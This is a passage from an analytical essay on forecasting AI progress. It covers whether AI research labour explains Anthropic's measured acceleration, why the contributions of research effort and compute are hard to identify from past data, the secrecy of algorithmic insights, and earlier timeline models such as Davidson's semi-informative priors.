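If it has grown since, it could change Cotra's result considerably. For example, if AI helped researchers choose experiments so well that they learned twice as much from the same compute, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress would take a labour uplift of 4.5 instead of 9. Combined with Kwa's uplift of 2.5, the better experiments would make algorithmic progress 2.2 times as fast and the overall pace 1.6 times as fast, which is close to the AI-driven part of METR's estimate. The doubling is only an assumption, but it shows how AI could in principle account for most of the acceleration without making anyone ten times as productive.

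### Other explanations for the acceleration

AI may not be the main reason Anthropic sped up. nostalgebraist suggests another explanation in a response to METR's assessment, posted in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Frontier ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. That acceleration came from OpenAI, and the scores of Anthropic's models didn't speed up by a similar amount until late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, which were too weak to help much then. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's shouldn't have the same cause as OpenAI's, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic may have got working later.

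This would help explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, since some of them had already sped up during the comparison period. It is also a problem for the view that AI labour is the main cause. On that view, OpenAI's progress should have sped up a second time, because its engineers use coding agents too, but nostalgebraist sees no sign of that in the public scores.

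The timing is also a problem for this explanation. According to Kwa, code output at Anthropic was only 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025. By the conversion above, that would have raised the overall pace by little more than 10%. METR accepts that other factors mattered at that stage. But if AECI scores have risen at a fairly steady rate since October 2025, those factors must have shrunk about as fast as AI's contribution grew. That is possible, but a single lasting cause would be a simpler explanation.

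The evidence isn't good enough to rule out either explanation. With so few models to plot, a gradual acceleration can look like a single change of slope. Public scores also leave out models that companies use only internally. Mowshowitz notes that adding Anthropic's internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Nobody has published the equivalent for OpenAI. METR also saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and on the compute used in each training stage, which is what one would want for testing nostalgebraist's explanation. METR's reasons for crediting AI with 80% are redacted, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust its judgement.

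Another objection is that part of the apparent acceleration may be a one-off jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that it also fits a jump with Claude Mythos, Anthropic's larger model family, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against a jump followed by a smaller acceleration. If AI caused all of that acceleration, the labour uplift needed in the starting case would fall from 9 to about 5.

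Even if AI is the cause, the acceleration may not extend to all of AI research. Epoch AI cautioned that the 2024 speedup might not apply to tasks whose answers are hard to verify, and METR's result has the same limitation. Anthropic's models also score near the maximum on a growing number of the company's benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to measure.

The next few models should help separate the explanations. If AI labour is driving progress, AECI scores should rise even faster as models improve, and the rise in OpenAI's scores should speed up again. If Anthropic was only late to reasoning models, its progress should stay near its present rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024.

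## Why the effect of insights cannot be read off separately from the timeline

Anthropic's redactions make it harder to find out why its progress sped up, but publishing all the evidence would not settle the question. METR saw the evidence that Anthropic redacted and still thought that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A forecaster needs to know how capability would have changed if only compute or only research effort had changed. Records of past progress don't show this, because all three rose together.

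### Insights and capability raise each other

Suppose a company's models would gain 10 ECI points in a year at normal research speed, and each point gained speeds up research by 5% of that normal speed. A forecaster might reason that the models will be 5 points better on average during the year, so AI will speed up research by 25%. That raises the forecast to 12.5 points. But models that gain 12.5 points speed up research by more than 25%, so the forecast has to rise again. The forecaster has to solve for the gain and the speedup together, which gives about 13 points and an average speedup of 30%.

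The same problem affects past data. If a company gained 13 points in a year when its researchers worked 30% faster, the extra speed partly caused the gain, and the gain caused the extra speed. Economists have a similar difficulty with supply and demand, since both affect the price of wheat and the amount sold. A bad harvest helps them separate the two because it changes supply but not demand. AI has few events that change only one side in this way. For example, companies can use new chips both to train better models and to run more experiments.

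In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) list strong correlations between inputs and outputs among the main obstacles to measuring how research produces progress. They often find that no measure of research input explains the data significantly better than assuming research has no effect. Research does have an effect, so the problem is probably the data.

### Counting the same speedup twice

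A fitted trend already includes the normal flow of insights and whatever help AI gave in finding them. Suppose a company's models gained 20 points last year, twice what they would have gained without AI's help, and a milestone is 40 points away. At last year's rate, the models will reach it in two years. Doubling the 10 points a year that people would have managed alone gives the same answer. A forecaster who extrapolates last year's rate and then halves the wait "because AI doubles the pace" counts AI's help twice and gets one year.

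The trend includes only the help AI has given so far, so a forecaster still has to account for any further speedup. If AI soon goes from doubling the pace of progress to tripling it, progress will be 1.5 times as fast as last year. The forecaster should adjust the trend only by that factor of 1.5.

Working out the right factor is harder when AI's help grew during the period used to fit the trend. If models gained 10 points in the first year and 20 in the second, the average is 15 points a year, and a forecaster has to multiply it by 1.33 to get the current rate. To work out how much of the rise came from AI, the forecaster would need to know how much AI helped in each year, which is the quantity in dispute. METR's comparison has a mild version of this problem. Its baseline runs to October 2025, eight months after Anthropic released Claude Code, so it already includes some help from AI.

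### Compute and software grew together

Nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers usually infer it from the part of capability growth that training compute doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to the way economists infer technological progress from the growth that labour and capital leave unexplained. With *C* for capability, *A* for algorithmic efficiency and *T* for training compute, the usual assumption is

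C = A × T

so *A* is just *C* divided by *T*. They contrast this with an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to make use of them:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose the second formula is true, *A* stays at 1,000 throughout, and compute grows from 10 to 100. Capability rises from 100 to 10,000. An analyst who uses the first formula will divide capability by compute, get 10 and then 100, and report a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, even though there were no new insights. If compute then stays at 100, no algorithm can raise capability above 10,000.

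Real progress is unlikely to be this extreme, but some insights do depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues therefore suggest that the steady rate of algorithmic progress may be due more to steady growth in compute than to new discoveries.

Even so, progress might continue if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their companies kept building larger models. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that improve small training runs, as university researchers already do. We can't tell from past data how well this would work, because leading companies have not had to do it.

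Research inputs have the same problem. Suppose research staff, experiment compute and algorithmic efficiency all triple each year, roughly the rates that Cunningham and colleagues used, so that the return to research is 1 when both inputs count. Any split of the credit between staff and compute then fits the past equally well, but the splits lead to very different forecasts if experiment compute stops growing:

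| Labour's weight in research | Yearly gain in *A* while both inputs triple | Eventual yearly gain if only staff keep tripling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3× | none |
| One-third | 3× | 1.4× |
| One-half | 3× | 1.7× |
| 1 | 3× | 3× |

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the case where labour has no weight. Algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute, and the time horizon depends on effective compute. Since the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of the horizon. Under OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years.

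These large delays depend on the assumption that labour never limits progress, which Whitfill and colleagues call contestable. Under that assumption, AI researchers can't cause a software explosion, so the model rules one out from the start. Their experiments support a different part of the model, the link between training compute and capability. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, where the training method was nearly constant, the horizon rose with training compute along a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales. Someone who thinks labour drives algorithmic progress could accept that result too. Whitfill and colleagues also show that adding labour to the model leaves its main equation unchanged if staff and compute grow at similar rates.

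### What steady growth can identify

The Jones equation can be written with *R* for research effort and a constant θ (theta) for how productive research is overall:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ

If *A* grows at a steady rate, the right-hand side must stay constant, so the rise in *R*^λ has to cancel the fall in *A*^(−β) exactly. With *g* for the growth rate of each quantity, this means

λ × g_R = β × g_A

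or λ/β = g_A/g_R. Dividing one growth rate by the other therefore gives the return to research, *r*. It doesn't give λ or β separately, and any pair with the right ratio fits just as well.

The difference matters as soon as AI quickly adds a lot of research effort. Suppose *A* and *R* have both been tripling each year, so *r* is 1. Now suppose research effort rises tenfold overnight and keeps tripling each year from its new level. The table compares two pairs of values that fit the past equally well.

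| After a tenfold rise in research effort | λ = β = 1 | λ = β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate speedup in algorithmic progress | 10× | 1.8× |
| Rise in *A* over the next year | 21-fold | 6-fold |
| Wait for a 21-fold rise in *A* | 1.0 years | 1.8 years |
| Eventual lead over the old path | 10-fold | 10-fold |

Without the extra effort, a 21-fold rise would have taken 2.8 years. So the same tenfold increase in effort brings the date forward by either 21 months or 12, and a forecaster can't tell from the earlier record which to expect.

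More years of data help only if growth has varied, since each year of steady growth repeats the same equation. Erdil and colleagues calculate that estimating λ, β and θ takes at least four measurements of *A*, and more if the data contain noise. The estimates also depend on how the analyst treats irregular progress, such as the chess program Stockfish's sudden improvement in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. Erdil and colleagues find that seemingly small changes in the assumed pattern of noise can substantially change the estimates of λ, β and *r*.

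The changes in growth that could help estimate λ and β also make the simple estimate of *r* unreliable. Immediately after the tenfold rise in the example, *g*_A/*g*_R is 10 in one case and 1.8 in the other, though the true *r* is still 1 in both. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat the ratio as valid only while algorithmic progress is roughly steady. Progress may no longer be steady. They quote a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

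### Milestones defined by research ability

Some milestones are defined partly by AI's effect on research. For example, the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is defined by a large enough AI contribution to research, so a forecaster can't first settle how much AI will contribute and then ask when SAR will arrive.

Lifland and colleagues, for example, previously used METR's time horizon to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive, but nobody knew what horizon it would need. In August 2026 they added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They estimate how long the uplift minus 1 takes to double, and extrapolate until the uplift reaches the level they expect of an Automated Coder.

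Suppose, for illustration, that this level is 17, today's uplift is 3, and the uplift minus 1 doubles every six months. The uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 2 to 16, which takes three doublings, or 18 months. If today's uplift is actually 5, only two doublings remain, which take 12 months. The higher uplift may also mean that AI is improving faster than the forecaster thought, which would shorten the doubling time and make the date earlier still. The forecaster can make both changes if there is evidence for each, but a doubling time estimated from recent progress already includes some of the faster improvement.

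Reaching a milestone in another field, such as a robot that can repair plumbing, still depends on the pace of AI research. But the milestone isn't defined in terms of that pace, so a forecaster can at least use different evidence to estimate how much progress remains and how fast research is moving.

### One measurement, three dates

Suppose a milestone is four years away at the old rate of progress, and someone has just measured the current pace at exactly twice that rate. The date still depends on what the pace does next. If it falls back at once, the wait is four years, and if it stays doubled, the wait is two. If it goes on doubling every year, the pace after *t* years is 2 × 2^*t* times the old rate. The milestone then arrives when

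2 × (2^t − 1) / ln 2 = 4

which gives about 1.25 years.

| What the pace does next | Total wait | Progress after six months, in years at the old rate | Wait still left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls back to the old rate | 4 years | 0.5 | 3.5 years |
| Stays doubled | 2 years | 1.0 | 1.5 years |
| Keeps doubling every year | 1.25 years | 1.2 | 0.75 years |

The measurement is consistent with a pace that then falls back, stays doubled or keeps rising. Waiting six months would help identify the first case but would do much less to separate the other two, because their progress would differ by only about 20%. That difference is well within the uncertainty of METR's estimate for Anthropic, yet the remaining wait is twice as long in one case as in the other.

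Measuring today's pace more accurately wouldn't remove the disagreement either. If the pace stays constant, the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3 times the old rate, give waits of 3.1 and 1.3 years. Even if today's pace were known to be exactly twice the old rate, uncertainty about how it will change would leave a range of waits at least as wide.

Each path corresponds to a different explanation for the speedup. Progress might slow again if the gain came from a new method that companies were still scaling up. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after METR's January update, predicted that the time horizon would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. A company can increase spending on one kind of training very quickly while that training is a small part of its budget, but not after it has become a large part.

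The pace might stay doubled if AI's growing help only just made up for ideas getting harder to find. It would keep rising if each improvement in AI added more to research than the next improvement required. Cotra takes this possibility seriously and notes that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This makes continued acceleration more plausible, but it falls well short of showing that the pace will double again.

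### Davidson's three stages

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 18 November 2026) separates two conclusions that people might draw from METR's assessment. One is that AI will automate AI research sooner, and the other is that progress will keep accelerating after it does. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, considers the evidence strong for earlier automation and moderate for continued acceleration.

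To judge the second conclusion, he divides the feedback loop into three stages:

1. Higher ECI scores give a company more AI research labour.
2. More labour raises total research effort, which also depends on compute.
3. More research effort produces higher ECI scores.

Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he used to think. ECI scores rose by about two years' worth of progress, while quality-adjusted research labour rose by far more than he would have expected from that. His conclusion relies on the indirect estimates of labour uplift, so it is only as reliable as they are.

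His view of the second stage has changed only slightly. He too takes the doubled pace as evidence against the most severe compute bottlenecks, but he thinks compute could still limit progress to several times today's pace. In a version from six days earlier, he went further and wrote that the evidence ruled out strong bottleneck views. He doesn't treat the doubled pace as a test of whether algorithmic progress could continue without ever larger training runs in either version.

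At the third stage, doubting that AI contributed much implies that research effort is more productive than expected. Suppose algorithmic progress has become three times as fast, which is roughly what doubling the overall pace requires, and a forecaster had expected that doubling research effort would double the rate of progress. If AI tripled total research effort, the forecaster can keep that view. If AI raised effort by only half, each unit of effort must now produce twice as much progress as expected. If AI contributed nothing and other inputs grew as usual, each unit must produce three times as much.

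Davidson argues that someone who doubts that AI caused the speedup should raise their estimate of the return to research by more than someone who credits AI. A higher return would make the feedback loop stronger later, when AI supplies most of the effort. He allows an exception if other inputs, such as hiring or experiment compute, also sped up significantly. This exception could matter because METR's confident finding covers only training compute.

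Research can also become more productive for a while without any change in the return to research as the Jones equation defines it. If a breakthrough such as reinforcement learning for reasoning makes a new set of easy improvements available, it raises θ. Each doubling of *A* then takes less time, but progress still accelerates under full automation only if λ exceeds β, which does not depend on θ. Davidson's earlier version used reinforcement learning as its example of progress becoming easier. That example supports a stronger loop only if similar breakthroughs keep coming as research effort grows, or if this one keeps producing gains for a long time.

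Davidson doesn't think the evidence is overwhelming. He writes that it "could still go either way", and he is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project. He also expects full automation to make AI progress much faster, even if progress then stops accelerating.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

A controlled experiment would address the problem most directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, so that the two no longer rise together. This would be expensive, though less so with AI labour than with human labour. A short experiment would mostly measure λ, because the supply of ideas wouldn't have time to run down much. Combining that estimate of λ with a reliable estimate of *r* from an earlier period of steady growth would also give β. However, the experiment could miss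 the duplication that occurs when a whole company adds researchers at once.

METR has already run a small experiment of this general kind, described by Cunningham and colleagues. METR varied how much an AI agent could spend on speeding up the NanoGPT training run, and compared the results with an estimate that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. The agent found some improvements cheaply, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. This suggests that running AI researchers for longer may add little once they have found the easy improvements. The results came from one run on one small task, so they are weak evidence of what better models could do across a whole research programme.

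Companies could also ask their research managers how much faster progress would be with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If the answers were 1.4, 1.4 and 2 times, doubling either input alone would help. If they were 1.1, 1.1 and 2 times, doubling one would help little without doubling the other. The survey would take little effort, though managers may misjudge this as badly as programmers have misjudged their own speed.

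Spending data would help measure how fast research effort grows. Weighting each input's growth rate by its share of the research budget, as Ho and Whitfill did for OpenAI, measures this growth correctly if the company chooses its inputs to keep costs down. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

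Even one missing budget share can change the conclusion. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples each year while staff double, experiment compute triples and the compute used to run AI researchers grows tenfold. Suppose also that experiments cost twice as much as staff. If AI researchers take up 2% of the budget, *r* is about 1.1, but if they take up 20%, it is about 0.9. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on this share. If a company misjudges what its inputs are worth, it will also spend the wrong amounts on them, and the shares will reflect its beliefs rather than the inputs' true effects.

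The other possibility is to wait for compute growth to change while software research continues as before. Anthropic's recent progress is a partial example because it sped up without training compute growing faster. That counts against the simplest version of the model by Whitfill and colleagues, unless experiment compute grew faster instead. They also say the model would stop working if a software explosion began.

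A slowdown in compute growth would be a better test. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months, algorithms account for half of the progress, and compute growth then halves. If algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute, the doubling time should eventually rise to 14 months. If it depends entirely on labour, and labour keeps growing as before, the doubling time should rise only to about nine months. But Whitfill and colleagues think growth in staff and compute could plausibly slow down together. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a company short of compute would have fewer of them.

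## Why a future insight is hard to foresee or to disclose

Better experiments could show how much research effort contributes to AI progress, but they wouldn't reveal which method researchers will find next. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can know that in advance, however much evidence they have about the past.

### Popper's argument

Popper set out the argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book that attacks theories claiming to predict the course of history. As Mises Wire summarises it, there are three steps:

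1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper believed he had proved this "for strictly logical reasons", a phrase that Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes from the preface. The argument depends mostly on its second step, and the case for that step is that predicting an idea in full means already having it. Someone who precisely predicted the transformer in 2015, for example, would have had to explain how the design works, and so would have invented it two years early.

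This argument is convincing only about the content of an insight, and the second step covers much more than that. Someone in 2015 could have predicted that researchers would find a network design better suited to parallel chips, without knowing what it would look like. They could also have estimated how often such insights arrive and how large they tend to be. Past rates may not continue, especially if AI changes how fast research goes, but that is an empirical problem unrelated to Popper's logic.

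### Forecasting a discovery without knowing what it is

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, estimates the chance of a discovery he can't describe. The human brain shows that an algorithm for learning human-level abilities exists. Erdil estimates that evolution used at most 10^45 operations to find it, and that AI developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30 in total. He assumes that developers are equally likely to find such an algorithm at any order of magnitude between their total and evolution's. If their total rises a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, which gives them a 16–20% chance of finding one by then.

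Erdil rounds this to 20%, then halves it in case the model is wrong. He thinks the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 is higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute. The result depends heavily on the assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely, which has little evidence behind it. Still, the method is a legitimate way to put a probability on an unknown insight.

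Not knowing what a future insight will be does more harm to forecasts of what AI will be able to do. In a 2013 economics paper that Erdil quotes, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could only do tasks for which a programmer could write out the rules. Deep learning proved this wrong within a decade. Erdil also reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which omits both programming and mathematics.

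Anthropic's Dario Amodei described the same split in a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said AI had improved as fast as he expected, give or take a year or two, but he wasn't sure he would have predicted "the specific direction of code". An error like that matters little to a forecast of general capability, but a lot to a forecast of when an Automated Coder will arrive.

### Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi

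Even people who are about to make a discovery may think it is far away. Yudkowsky (2017) gives two examples in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. By his account, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Three years later he oversaw the first such reaction.

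Yudkowsky argues that when people say something is fifty years away, they often mean only that they can't see how to do it. They would feel much the same if the missing idea were two years away. He expects that researchers working toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, likewise won't know after each breakthrough how many more they need.

However, people remember these two cases because the forecasts failed so badly. Yudkowsky accepts that other scientists said fifty years and were right, but people don't tell stories about them. To judge a forecast of "fifty years", we would need to know how often experts make it when a discovery is near and when it is far away. If nine in ten make it either way, the forecast is useless. If nine in ten make it when the discovery is far away but only three in ten when it is near, it is useful evidence.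 We can't tell from two examples which is closer to the truth. Fermi's forecast may not even have been a mistake, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

Other people did foresee these developments. The physicist Leo Szilard filed a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, five years before Fermi expressed his doubts, and later had the British Admiralty keep it secret.

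Amodei gives a more recent example in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a March 2025 event at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). He and his colleagues at OpenAI measured how models improved with scale when training one cost $1,000 to $10,000, and they forecast that the trend would hold at costs of up to $10 billion. Amodei later worried that a shortage of data might end the trend, but reasoning models, which OpenAI developed first, largely removed that worry. So the trend continued partly because of an insight from outside Amodei's current company, Anthropic. This is Amodei's own account, and people selectively remember their successful forecasts.

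Good forecasters may get no warning either. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start, and it is still 20 just before the last roll. A forecaster who knows the exact odds can say that the chance of finishing within 14 rolls is slightly better than even, but can't say which roll will be the last. If insights arrive like this, a forecast that stays the same until the day of the discovery isn't necessarily a bad one.

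### Secrets a few lines long

Someone already knows part of what outsiders don't know about future AI. Yudkowsky points out that the timing of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, but most forecasters have only average knowledge. Secrecy at AI companies widens that gap.

In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said that Anthropic tells staff about a given compute multiplier only if they need to know. Very few people know all of them. Many employees therefore also have only part of the evidence, and a researcher who is confident about 2027 may know about one excellent multiplier and be guessing about the rest.

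Amodei also said that some of the secrets are "like a one line equation", and at CFR he spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". A secret that short is hard to keep while explaining a forecast that depends on it. For example, a researcher who explains that a particular kind of data filtering has tripled efficiency has told a capable rival where to look.

A rival may sometimes be able to reproduce an insight after learning only that it works. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 that hid the model's reasoning from users. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, considers essentially a replication. He thinks R1 was probably very cheap to produce, because the kind of training behind it was new and small amounts of spending still brought large gains. It isn't clear how much OpenAI's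 example helped, since DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea.

Statistics on the size of gains are safer to publish because they don't reveal how to achieve them. In the same essay, Amodei writes that leading companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and very occasionally about 10. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, these are equal to roughly one, four and twelve months of growth. But outsiders can't add up the gains without knowing how many there were, and most of the gains are probably already included in the trend.

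### How far a disclosure moves the date

If a rival would never have found an insight alone, publishing it brings forward the date the rival reaches a milestone by the insight's full value. More often, the rival would have found it anyway, *d* months later. With steady growth, the rival's effective compute after *d* months is the same whether it learned the insight at the start or at the end, so publishing doesn't change the date of any later milestone.

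The feedback loop changes this, because the rival has better AI researchers in the meantime. Take the fully automated model from earlier, in which each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. Learning early about an insight that doubles efficiency brings every later milestone forward by

(1 − 0.76) × *d* months

If *d* is four months, this is about one month. The date when anyone first reaches the milestone may move even less, because the company that discovered the insight already has it. That date moves only if a rival overtakes the company or combines the insight with something the company lacks.

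### MIRI's policy of non-disclosure

The calculation assumes that the insight's value is known. MIRI was worried about insights whose uses nobody could yet see. In 2018 it decided to keep most of its research internal unless it had a specific reason to publish (Nate Soares, *2018 Update*, 2018).

MIRI was looking for concepts that would help developers build AI with the goals they intended. Soares thought these might turn out to be like interval arithmetic, which tracks the error in a calculation but doesn't make it faster. Publishing that kind of concept would be safe. Or they might be like probability theory, which was central to the development of machine learning even though it can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself. He found it very difficult to tell the two kinds apart in advance. This is Popper's problem again, because knowing where an insight leads requires knowing some of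 the insights that follow from it. Soares concluded that MIRI might have to delay publication for a very long time.

He also had a more practical reason. MIRI's researchers noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they hadn't had time to think through. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed not to share anything.

The case for secrecy also depended on timelines. Soares argued that if AGI was very close, MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence capabilities research, so publishing them would carry less risk. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close AGI was, and Soares didn't want a policy that was safe only if timelines were short. MIRI therefore needed a view of the timeline to decide whether to publish, even though publishing might change it.

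Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get less feedback from other researchers, and give donors less evidence about whether its work was worth funding. Secrecy can also withhold the reasons for a conclusion, and Soares said that he was trying to convey what he believed "but not necessarily why".

### What outsiders can infer from confidence

If someone says that AI is near but that the reasons are too dangerous to publish, critics can't look for mistakes in the argument. A forecaster with no special knowledge can say the same thing. Companies and safety organisations also have an incentive to say it, because optimism helps companies raise money and urgency helps safety organisations do so. MIRI's willingness to make things harder for its own donors is some evidence that it was sincere, though it could still have been wrong.

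Outsiders can still learn something from a forecaster's confidence, but how much depends on how confident the forecaster would have been without a secret insight. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company has an insight large enough to shorten timelines by a year, and that its staff would sound confident 90% of the time if it did. If they would sound confident 60% of the time without one, hearing them sound confident raises the chance only to 14%. If they would sound confident just 10% of the time without one, it raises the chance to 50%. A sceptic's sudden change of mind is therefore better evidence of an insight than another optimistic interview from a chief executive. Ten confident colleagues are also much weaker evidence than ten confident independent forecasters, because the colleagues may all be relying on the same secret.

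In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would probably be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* judges that he had been too aggressive about AI coding, or at least about how quickly people would adopt it, but that his view of the overall pace had held up to within a year or two. This track record suggests that his general expectations deserve more trust than his specific short-term dates.

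Short-term predictions are still worth asking for, because outsiders can check them without learning the secret insight behind them. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. Most had just agreed that AGI was very far off, but after a silence only two answered. One predicted that AI would not reach 80% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Within months a system had reached about 70%. A forecaster with private reasons to expect AGI soon could instead name the most impressive thing they expect AI to do in the next six months.

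Forecasters could also publish two probabilities, one based on public evidence alone and one based on everything they know. If these were 30% and 50%, readers who distrust the secret evidence could use the lower figure. Another option is to let an independent group see evidence that the public can't, as Anthropic did with METR.

A secret insight that a company already has can justify confidence about its next model or two. It is a much weaker reason to be confident about a forecasted date ten years away, which depends mostly on insights that nobody has had yet.

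## Forecasts that take the arrival of insights as given

Nobody can list the insights still needed for advanced AI, but a forecaster can guess how fast they will arrive and use that rate to estimate a date. Three forecasts did this between 2018 and 2021. The Median Group, a research group, counted past insights and extended the count into the future. Davidson treated AI research as a long series of attempts, any of which might succeed. Cotra assumed that better methods would cut the compute needed for advanced AI by a steady percentage each year. Economists would call the rate of insight in these forecasts exogenous, because the forecaster sets it outside the model and it doesn't depend on how capable AI has become.

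In a 2023 review, Epoch AI collected each method's probabilities for AGI or something close to it. Its staff also weighted five forecasting models, including these three, by how much they trusted each, with the weights adding up to 100%. The definitions of AGI differ somewhat, and Epoch AI had to interpolate some of the figures.

| Method | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date | Epoch AI's weight |
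|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Group's count of insights | 4% | 8% | 15% | After 3000 | 3% |
| Davidson's series of trials | 6% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 | 28% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 50% |

These dates now look late beside the AI Futures Project's forecasts of November 2026.

### A straight line through past insights

The Median Group started from a list of major technical insights in the history of AI, each at least as significant as the LSTM, the transformer's predecessor. The group then fitted a straight line to the number found since 1945, so its model adds the same number of insights every year.

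The user has to supply the fraction of the necessary insights that researchers have already found. Someone with a firm view can enter it directly. Anyone else can use a Pareto distribution, which spreads probability over a very wide range of totals. If researchers have found *n* insights so far, the chance that AGI needs more than *x* of them is

(n/x)^α

where α controls how quickly the chance falls as *x* rises. On a straight line that starts from zero in 1945, the number of insights is proportional to the years that have passed, which were 75 in 2020 and will be 105 in 2050. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 1 − (75/105)^α. Setting this equal to Epoch AI's figure of 8% gives an α of about 0.25. The same value gives 10% by 2060, 17% by 2100 and a median around the year 3145, all close to Epoch AI's figures.

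This α also helps explain why the median is so late. Each time the stock of insights doubles, there is a 16% chance that researchers reach the number they need, so it takes four doublings to bring the total chance to 50%. But at a constant rate, each doubling takes as long as all the research before it. The first doubling after 2020 takes 75 years, and the next three take 150, 300 and 600.

The date is late because the forecast combines a straight line with a wide distribution. Someone who was certain in 2020 that researchers had found exactly half the insights would get 2095 from the same line. If the stock of insights were instead expected to double every 20 years, the same Pareto distribution would give a median of 2100.

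Epoch AI points out that progress may not follow the straight line, because it could slow down if researchers have already found the easiest insights, or speed up as more people and money go into research. A constant rate is right only if these effects cancel out. A count also gives every insight above the bar the same weight, although the transformer mattered far more than most.

On the Median Group's line, researchers added only about 11% to the stock of insights between 2018 and 2026. Over roughly the same period, METR's time horizon rose more than a thousandfold. Enormous growth in compute, which the count leaves out, explains part of this gap. If compute made that much difference with so few new insights, the number of insights is a poor guide to how far away AGI is.

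### Research as a series of trials

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson (2021) avoided guessing how many insights remain. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and each year learned only how much effort had gone into AI research and whether anyone had built AGI. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than the cost of a human.

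A rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applies here. It treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success, and starts by assuming that every chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). After 64 years without AGI, the rule gave a 20% chance that it would arrive between 2020 and the end of 2036.

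Davidson thinks this is far too high, because the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first decade. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long a trial lasts. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance in the first decade rises to 99%.

His solution was to let the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial, written as 1/*N*. A second number, *v*, controls how quickly failures lower that chance. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

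1 / (N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case in which *N* is 2 and *v* is 1. Davidson mostly kept *v* at 1, which makes the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials

m / (N + n + m − 1)

He chose 1/300 as his central value for the probability of success in the first year. After 64 years of failure, the probability of success within the next 16 years is then 16/379, or about 4%.

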